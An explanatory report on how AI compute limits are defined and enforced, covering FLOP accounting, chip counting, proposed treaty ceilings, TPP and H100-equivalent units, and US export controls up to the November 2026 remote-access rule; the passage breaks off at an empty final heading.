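# Counting chips to limit AI compute: export controls, chip production, and large state-run AI services

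## What is a limit on AI compute, and what must be counted to enforce it?

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and specialised chips supply most of it. A compute limit caps that capacity or the amount of work done with it. A government can impose a limit on a rival by blocking chip sales to it, and states can accept one by treaty. In both cases, someone has to check whether the party under the limit has exceeded it, and that party may have good reasons to hide a violation.

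An outside inspector or analyst has to work out the amount of compute from how many chips there are, how fast they run, where they are and what they have been used for, because outsiders cannot measure it directly.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Language models process text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and each token requires arithmetic during both training and inference. A training run ends after weeks or months, but inference continues for as long as people use the service and grows with the number of users.

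Both kinds of work run on AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware, describes the main parts of an AI chip. A logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the die. Thousands of fine wires in a base layer, called the interposer, connect the die to the memory. Packaging joins these pieces into one device. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM in its recent Blackwell chip. Data centres house thousands of such chips and supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections.

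The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The unit of speed is FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15. Analysts often express a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed on paper. Four quantities then give the compute of a training run:

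*training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)*

Utilisation in this formula means the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100%, because in a large cluster the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

If 1,000 H100s run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (1,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

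Because the formula multiplies its terms, their errors multiply too. Suppose an outsider knows the number of chips only to within a factor of 1.5 either way, which is about the precision of the sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and knows only that utilisation is between 30% and 50%. The run in the example could have used between 1.6 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The outsider would know that the run broke a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but couldn't tell whether it broke a ceiling of 3 × 10^24.

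### Why governments count chips

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle try to restrict those. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for restricting chips instead. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Large-scale work is visible because it needs thousands of chips in one place and uses a lot of power. Each chip's capacity is a known number, and few firms make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce HBM, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

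Accounting for all electricity use would intrude on far more people than accounting for AI chips, because electricity has countless other uses, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Searching for a single huge data centre instead of counting chips could miss a training run spread over several sites, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect to become more common. They would monitor both data centres and chips, but rely more on the chips.

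China has its own chip supply chain, which weakens the case for counting chips, although Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. A more serious problem is that the same number of chips can train a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After three years, a model as capable as the one in the example would take 27 times less compute, and 37 H100s could train it in the same 90 days. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable models over time, and lowering it to compensate would mean looking for ever smaller groups of chips.

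### From the factory to the workload

An AI chip's logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are made in separate factories. Inspectors can count the silicon wafers used to make the dies, but this gives only an upper bound on finished chips, since some dies are defective and large dies fail more often than small ones. Memory gives a second bound. If each chip needs eight stacks of HBM, eight million stacks make at most a million chips. A packaging plant joins the dies and memory, and is the first place where someone can test, number and register a complete AI chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring one step earlier, when the logic dies and HBM are made, and continue through packaging and server assembly until the chips reach a declared data centre.

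Once chips go on sale, outsiders mostly rely on records to count them. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from company revenue, prices, analysts' figures and occasional direct disclosures. The estimates cover chips delivered, some of which may be sitting unused in storage, and don't subtract chips that owners have retired. Governments can also use customs data and reports of large payments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways around such records: shell companies, older chips, and domestically made chips that never cross a border.

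An inspector with access to a data centre can count the chips in it. Without access, large sites are easier to detect than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100e at about 10 megawatts, which requires cooling equipment that satellite images can reveal, while 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. The company that owns the chips may also not be the one using them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest. Enforcing a limit on use therefore requires a different list from enforcing a limit on ownership, because rented chips must be counted under the company that uses them.

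The last thing to count is the workload, which is what matters for a limit on training. An operator could log what every chip did and let inspectors check the log. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to have occurred. The 1,000 chips in the example supply 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator can prove that 2 million of those went to inference, the remaining 160,000 allow about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training at 40% utilisation, so those chips alone could not have exceeded a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. However, most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examine for checking such logs still need years of development.

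### Stock and flow

The chips made and sold each year are a flow that adds to the installed stock, which is all the chips in data centres at a given date. An export limit restricts the flow but does not affect the chips a buyer already has. A ceiling on training applies to any chip capable of it, old or new.

The existing stock of chips matters even though the industry is growing fast. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so chips from before that year made up only a third of it by the end. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e. A regime that registered only new chips would therefore leave about 5 million H100e uncounted, or 5,000 clusters of the size in the example.

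Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that known ones aren't used for anything forbidden. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as compute limits fall, because it is the only job in which enforcers don't know at the start that the chips exist.

### Limits, thresholds and who sets them

A limit forbids what lies above it. A threshold only triggers a duty, such as reporting or asking for approval. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP; runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To make the ban enforceable it adds a rule about speed: any group of chips with more than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must stand in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation take 7.3 days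 to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cheat with an unmonitored cluster would need great patience. (Those times assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in 16-bit. At the 16-bit speed they double.)

Proposals differ on where to set the limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which gave figures. The ceilings on training ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread. Two of the four also capped computing speed, one at 10^19 FLOP/s (roughly 10,000 H100s) and the other at 10^20 FLOP/s (roughly 100,000).

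All of these are proposals for limits that states would agree to, and no such limit exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international schemes at the conceptual or early negotiating stage and finds that they depend on technical tools, including meters built into chips, that nobody has yet developed to the necessary standard. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might be out of reach.

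The limits now in force are ones that a government imposes on others. The United States restricts exports of AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the most recent rule, from November 2026, which covers sales to third-party data centres abroad. Imposing a limit on others affects what evidence is available for counting. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by the cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, customs data, financial intelligence and informants on its own. Inspections of data centres and chip factories require the consent of the country concerned, and chips that report their own location or use require rules for manufacturers. A government that limits a rival can use the methods that need no cooperation, along with its own companies' sales records, but it cannot expect the rival to consent to inspections.

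### When a limit binds

A limit binds when the party under it would use more compute if the limit were lifted. A treaty can be legally binding without binding in this sense. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the operator with 1,000 H100s would have to stop its run after 29 days, so the ceiling binds. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, it could keep going for 79 years, so its number of chips limits it instead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, bound from the start, since the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships to comply. Their own ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would bind too, since between 50 and 100 existing models had taken more than that to train by mid-2025.

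It is harder to establish whether a limit reduces how much compute a party uses than whether the party has broken it. This requires estimating both the compute the party has and the compute it would have used without the limit. Inspectors cannot count the second amount, which has to be estimated from the party's money, its electricity supply and the demand for its services.

Both estimates are harder to make for a state-run deployment, an AI service that a government operates or directs on chips it controls. A government can search sales records, question technicians and send the police to find chips that a private company is hiding, but it won't do this to expose chips it is hiding itself. Scher and colleagues admit that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country undermines its own declarations.

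A ceiling on training does not restrict inference, the computation a deployed model uses to answer users. The draft would let existing models keep answering users on monitored chips. A government content to serve a finished model to its population could therefore comply with that ceiling indefinitely, and only a limit on the number of chips, or on their combined speed, could restrict the service. Large services use a lot of compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Over that year, it divided its compute roughly evenly between developing models, which includes research and training, and serving around a billion users.

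## In what units are compute limits written?

Existing rules and proposals set compute limits on four quantities: the number of operations used in one training run, the speed at which a system runs, the size of a chip cluster, and the size of a country's whole stock of chips.

### Operations in a training run

The best-known number is 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this matches the most advanced models and could pose a systemic risk. The number is a threshold rather than a limit, since the developer may still build and sell the model but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains why operations are convenient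 to count. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model.

There are two ways to measure the total compute used in training. The first is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. The second is to calculate it from the model and its training data, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A large gap between the two figures would give a regulator reason to doubt the developer's declaration.

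The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP. This lower limit covers every model that exists when the treaty takes effect. Developers have released many of these models openly, so states could not stop people from running them, but they could try to stop large modifications.

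The draft also specifies how to count operations of different precision. Chips can calculate with numbers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 bits, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, a developer could do twice as many operations under the same limit. The draft uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so operations on shorter numbers count in full.

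A limit on training compute doesn't account for abilities a model gains after training. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have improved results on hard problems by letting models compute for longer before they answer, which adds nothing to training compute. Erben and colleagues list this as one reason the link between training compute and capability has weakened.

### What counts towards the total

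The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", which leaves unclear whether to count failed runs, training data written by other models, and earlier versions of the same model. Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters, and allow specific exclusions. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) go further and would count all the technical work a developer does on the way to the final system, including preparing data and developing branches it later discards. They expect developers to move work into whatever category a narrow rule leaves out.

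In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's outputs, which takes far less compute than training the teacher did. If only the student's training counts, the total leaves out the part of the project that used the most compute. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which the company partly distilled it. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allow developers to leave out the teacher's compute, while the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines include it.

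*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP. A computation counts toward the total if changing its result could have changed the model's output. The total therefore includes computation by a teacher model and computation that produced synthetic data (training data written by a model). Fine-tuning adds to the total of the model it started from. The computation behind an input does not count if a person has significantly changed that input, and trial models that people reject do not count either.

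These differences can determine whether a project crosses a threshold. The table applies three rules to a hypothetical project. Its units are 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Part of the project | Final model only | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Two discarded runs | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training the student | 3 | 3 | 3 |
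| Fine-tuning the student | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

If the teacher were another company's open model, Casper and colleagues' total would drop to 8.5, below the threshold, while Aguirre's would stay at 12.5. Casper and colleagues exempt freely available resources because records of how others made them are poor and anyone can use them. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months, so that it can't publish a half-finished model and start counting from zero.

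They would also exempt work that only makes a model safer, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, so that a developer close to the threshold has no reason to skip it. They admit that this work is hard to distinguish from work that improves the model, and want developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. They also propose a separate threshold for spending, because data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, and a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows the price but often not the number of operations.

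All of this works for a regulator who can demand a company's records. An outsider counting a rival's chips could learn at most how many chip-hours a data centre supplied, not how those hours were divided among teacher models, student models and failed runs.

### The speed of a running system

Aguirre adds a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a system may run, which is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly for people to control. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. He offers all of these as starting values that governments could adjust.

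A cap in FLOP/s has to specify a number format. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which implies that a B200 is ten times as fast. In 8-bit arithmetic it is only about 2.5 times as fast, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). His two figures are consistent only if the H100s work with 16-bit numbers and the B200s with 4-bit ones.

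It is also unclear whether a million copies of one model count as one system. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, and each copy generates 50 tokens per second. One copy performs 10^13 FLOP/s and a million copies perform 10^19, a tenth of the cap, so they would be legal even if they counted as one system. Ten million copies would reach the cap. The half of OpenAI's compute that served users at the end of 2025 had a peak speed of about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, more than eight times what Aguirre would allow a single system.

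His formal definition divides the compute behind each new output by the time since the previous one, and includes only computations that could have affected that output. One user's conversation does not normally affect another's, so each copy of the model would be counted separately, and a chatbot service of any size would comply. But for a model that runs steadily, he also gives a rule of thumb that uses the total speed of the cluster, which would count all the copies together.

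Elsewhere he describes a system as connected networks and software, which suggests that connection is the test. A million copies sharing results on one project would then count as one system, but not if each were talking to a different person. This seems the better reading, since a coordinated group could act much faster than people can follow. However, an inspector would have to find out which copies exchange information, and a large public service would have no limit on its total speed.

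### Measuring chips: TPP and H100e

A limit on clusters or stocks needs a common measure for chips of different designs. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip's basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. The H100's TPP follows from its data sheet:

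*8-bit: 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 = 15,832*

*16-bit: 989 trillion operations per second × 16 = 15,824*

The results differ only through rounding, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. TPP multiplies by the length so that a chip gets roughly the same score whichever format its maker advertises. It excludes the "sparse" speeds that makers also quote, which are twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip many zeros.

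To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, an analyst can divide its TPP by about 15,800 or its 8-bit speed by 1,979. Epoch AI has used both methods. They give the same result for most chips, but Nvidia has recently sped up 4-bit arithmetic more than arithmetic at other precisions. Its B300 performs up to 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 H100-equivalents. Using 8-bit speed, Epoch AI counts even the GB300, a slightly faster version of the chip, as only 2.5. For work that can be done in 4-bit arithmetic, a B300 replaces nearly seven H100s, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and does that work at its 8-bit speed.

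Huawei's chips count for about the same under either method. Its Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit or 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so it counts as half an H100 either way. Epoch AI uses TPP to convert the 1.5 million chips it expects Huawei to make in 2026 into 880,000 H100e, and 8-bit speeds would give about 870,000. Compared with the same cap based on TPP, a cap in 8-bit H100e would therefore let a buyer of Nvidia's newest chips have about 1.5 times as many, but would make little difference to a country that relied on Huawei.

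Neither method accounts for memory. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export thresholds. The chip has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 at serving users.

A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token. The H20 reads about 4 trillion bytes per second, so with a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters it can write at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. The arithmetic for this takes about 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of the chip's 8-bit peak. The H100 has almost seven times the arithmetic speed but reads only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it could write at most 48 tokens per second.

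This advantage shrinks as a server answers more users each time it reads the parameters, because arithmetic then matters more. Arithmetic also matters more in training and in prefill, when a model processes the user's question before starting to answer. A limit in TPP or H100e is therefore a reasonable guide to how much training a set of chips can do, but a poor guide to how many people it can serve.

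### Clusters of more than 16 H100s

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s' worth of both speed (a TPP of 253,184) and memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if they work on a task together, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

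The memory test makes the rule much stricter for some chips. If only speed counted, an owner could keep 31 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips unmonitored, but each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the limit is 10. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H200 together with the H100, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, so the draft would allow nine H200s. The memory test is meant to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over several small clusters, each legal on its own.

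A limit of 16 H100s looks far too low to anyone who worries mainly about the largest models. Training one takes about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at 50% utilisation. One critic proposed a limit of 64 H100s, which would still need about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

Scher and colleagues are considering a run 500 times smaller, of 10^24 FLOP, which the same 16 chips would reach in two years with 8-bit arithmetic. The critic also allows little for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes little more than two years.

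So a limit of 16 H100s is not too low if 10^24 FLOP is the right ceiling, and it may be too high for post-training. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall, for example to eight, but they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 H100s to be hard to find.

They also chose 16 because few individuals own that much hardware. But Epoch AI finds that TPP per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the price of a cluster at the limit would fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $225,000 in 2027, and the rule would start to cover many more private owners.

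### A country's whole stock

The US government's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 was the closest thing to a legal cap on national chip stocks. It would have limited most countries' chip imports through 2027 to a combined TPP of 790 million per country, or about 50,000 H100s, with exemptions for approved companies. The Commerce Department dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. US export policy still uses TPP for large totals, and one rule sets a threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

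A national total in TPP or H100e has the same weaknesses as the unit. ChinaTalk estimates that 2.8 million H100e of compute is available to China. By its estimate, Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which contribute only 224,000 H100e to that total. If each H20 counted as one H100, as it reasonably could for serving users, they would contribute 1.5 million. More than a third of the 2.8 million comes from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a cap on imports would not cover.

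A chip's rated speed can also overstate its actual performance. ChinaTalk's conversion gives Huawei's Ascend 910C 77% of the H100's speed, but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that it performs only 60% as well. Two countries with the same number of H100e could therefore differ considerably in what they can do with their chips.

The relation between computing speed and useful service also changes over time. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long, many-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. A country limited to a fixed number of 8-bit H100e could still have expanded such services by replacing old chips with newer ones of the same total speed.

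### How better algorithms erode a fixed number

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 can be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24, and the developer no longer has to notify the Commission. At this rate, the thousandfold gap between Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP and the draft treaty's 10^24 equals little more than six years of progress. A developer that obeyed the treaty's limit in 2032 could train a model as capable as one that Aguirre's cap allowed in 2025.

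Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Aguirre uses a slower rate, a 2.5-fold saving each year in image recognition, but still concedes that a compute limit will not stay useful for very long if that rate holds for the most capable systems.

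Governments can respond by changing the limit, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want the EU threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it would have to rise as developers build larger ones. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds every three or six months. A ceiling meant to limit capability would instead have to fall by two thirds every year. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

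Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, and allow only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP. They regard the ban as regrettable but necessary, because otherwise the limit would eventually have to cover ordinary consumer computers. The ban would require much more of governments than a limit on chips does. Governments would have to enforce it by monitoring researchers, since counting chips would not reveal new algorithms.

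## How do US export controls limit the compute China can buy or rent?

US export controls apply to individual transactions, and no US rule caps the total compute that China may hold. A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls. For the most advanced chips, BIS's default is to refuse. For most of the time since 2022, the rules set how powerful a chip could be before it needed a licence, and Chinese companies could buy as many weaker chips as Nvidia would sell them.

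The controls also apply outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and other companies often assemble the servers in third countries. The United States claims authority over these products under the foreign direct product rule, because their makers rely on American technology. A Taiwanese firm that ships a server from Malaysia to China therefore needs the same licence as an exporter in California.

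### From chip speed to memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, together with controls on supercomputers and factory equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that later became TPP and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS included link speed because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results.

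Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and had links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, with slower links but the same speed in AI arithmetic. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links, so a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needs a licence whatever its connections. A chip also needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025).

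The rules consider density because a designer could otherwise avoid the licence requirement by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. A quarter of that chip would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main threshold, but it would still need a licence because its density would still be 19.4.

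Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 where a lower band of controls began, and its density is about 2.9. The rules did not limit how many H20s could be sold, so Chinese companies could legally buy the roughly 1.5 million in ChinaTalk's estimate.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its list of controlled products, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The control applies to any memory stack whose bandwidth divided by its area exceeds a threshold, and every stack then in production exceeded it. This affects Chinese chip designers, who need to buy memory for their own processors. The control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could continue to sell the H20. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of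 its memory and interconnect bandwidth, but that summer it agreed to grant licences.

### Country allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration made the first attempt to limit the volume of chip exports in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips worldwide, but exempted 18 close allies. China and other embargoed countries stayed under the existing near-ban. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

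Several routes bypassed the allocation, which made it much looser than it looked. A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without the order counting towards the allocation. Thirty such buyers could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's three-year allocation. A company from one of these countries could also apply for approval as a "national validated end user", which would let it build up to 5.06 billion TPP, or 320,000 H100s, in a single country by the end of 2027. That is more than six times the country's own allocation.

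Large American cloud companies had a separate route, which required them to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. A company with 5 million H100e could have placed 350,000 in Malaysia. The rule would have given the US government a say over who built these data centres and a record of the large ones, but it would not have capped any country at 50,000 H100s.

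The rule was aimed at China, although its allocations applied to other countries. Chips in a third country can end up in China, or a Chinese company can rent them without moving them. Limiting every country's stock leaves fewer chips available for either purpose.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, so for 18 months companies were unsure which of its provisions still applied.

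### H200 sales and the 50% ceiling

In January 2026 the government opened a legal route for much more powerful chips than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a TPP of 36,000 or more, so they do not qualify.

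Under the policy, the total TPP of each type of chip shipped to China may not exceed half the TPP of that chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales will not cause shortages for American buyers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before they go to China. The US government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

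This ceiling depends on how many H200s US customers buy. If they bought a million, Chinese companies could buy 500,000, equal to 500,000 H100e. That would be more than half of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The H200s would provide even more capacity than the H100e figure suggests for serving users, because an H200 reads its memory 1.4 times as fast as an H100. Only Nvidia and the US government can calculate the actual ceiling, because Nvidia does not publish its H200 sales by country.

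Licences did not quickly lead to deliveries. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. It had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports. The Chinese government wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and can block purchases that the US permits. If it does, Chinese policy, rather than the 50% ceiling, limits how many H200s arrive.

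### Renting chips abroad

All of these rules governed where chips could be sent. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that Nvidia was not allowed to send to China.

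Companies built a large business on this difference. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute includes rented chips equivalent to more than 900,000 H100s.

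Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that US officials were studying Chinese companies' remote rentals of Nvidia chips by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them. In November, Nvidia introduced its own limit, which required its cloud partners to meet a 51% non-Chinese quota, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If the quota applies to capacity, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies.

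### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The government's own restriction took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of compute to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries that includes China. A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP in aggregate.

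Renting out a computer is still not an export by itself. The rule controls shipping the chip for this particular use, and treats a later change of use as a new transfer that needs its own licence. For example, a Thai data centre that bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for Thai customers would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, and so would any later owner of the chips. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. Data centres and exporters have to investigate who owns or controls those customers, and indirect access through a reseller also counts.

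US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not cover foreign-made servers that contain controlled chips.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy more Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that already has all the hardware it needs. A separate clause gives qualifying shipments already in transit about 30 days to arrive.

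BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos on online shops and social media, because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But these systems run on the same chips as language models, so the exemption depends on knowing what a customer uses the hardware for. A Chinese social media company could rent 10,000 H100s for recommendations and use some of them to train a chatbot, and the data centre's owner might not be able to tell.

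### What 12 million TPP can do

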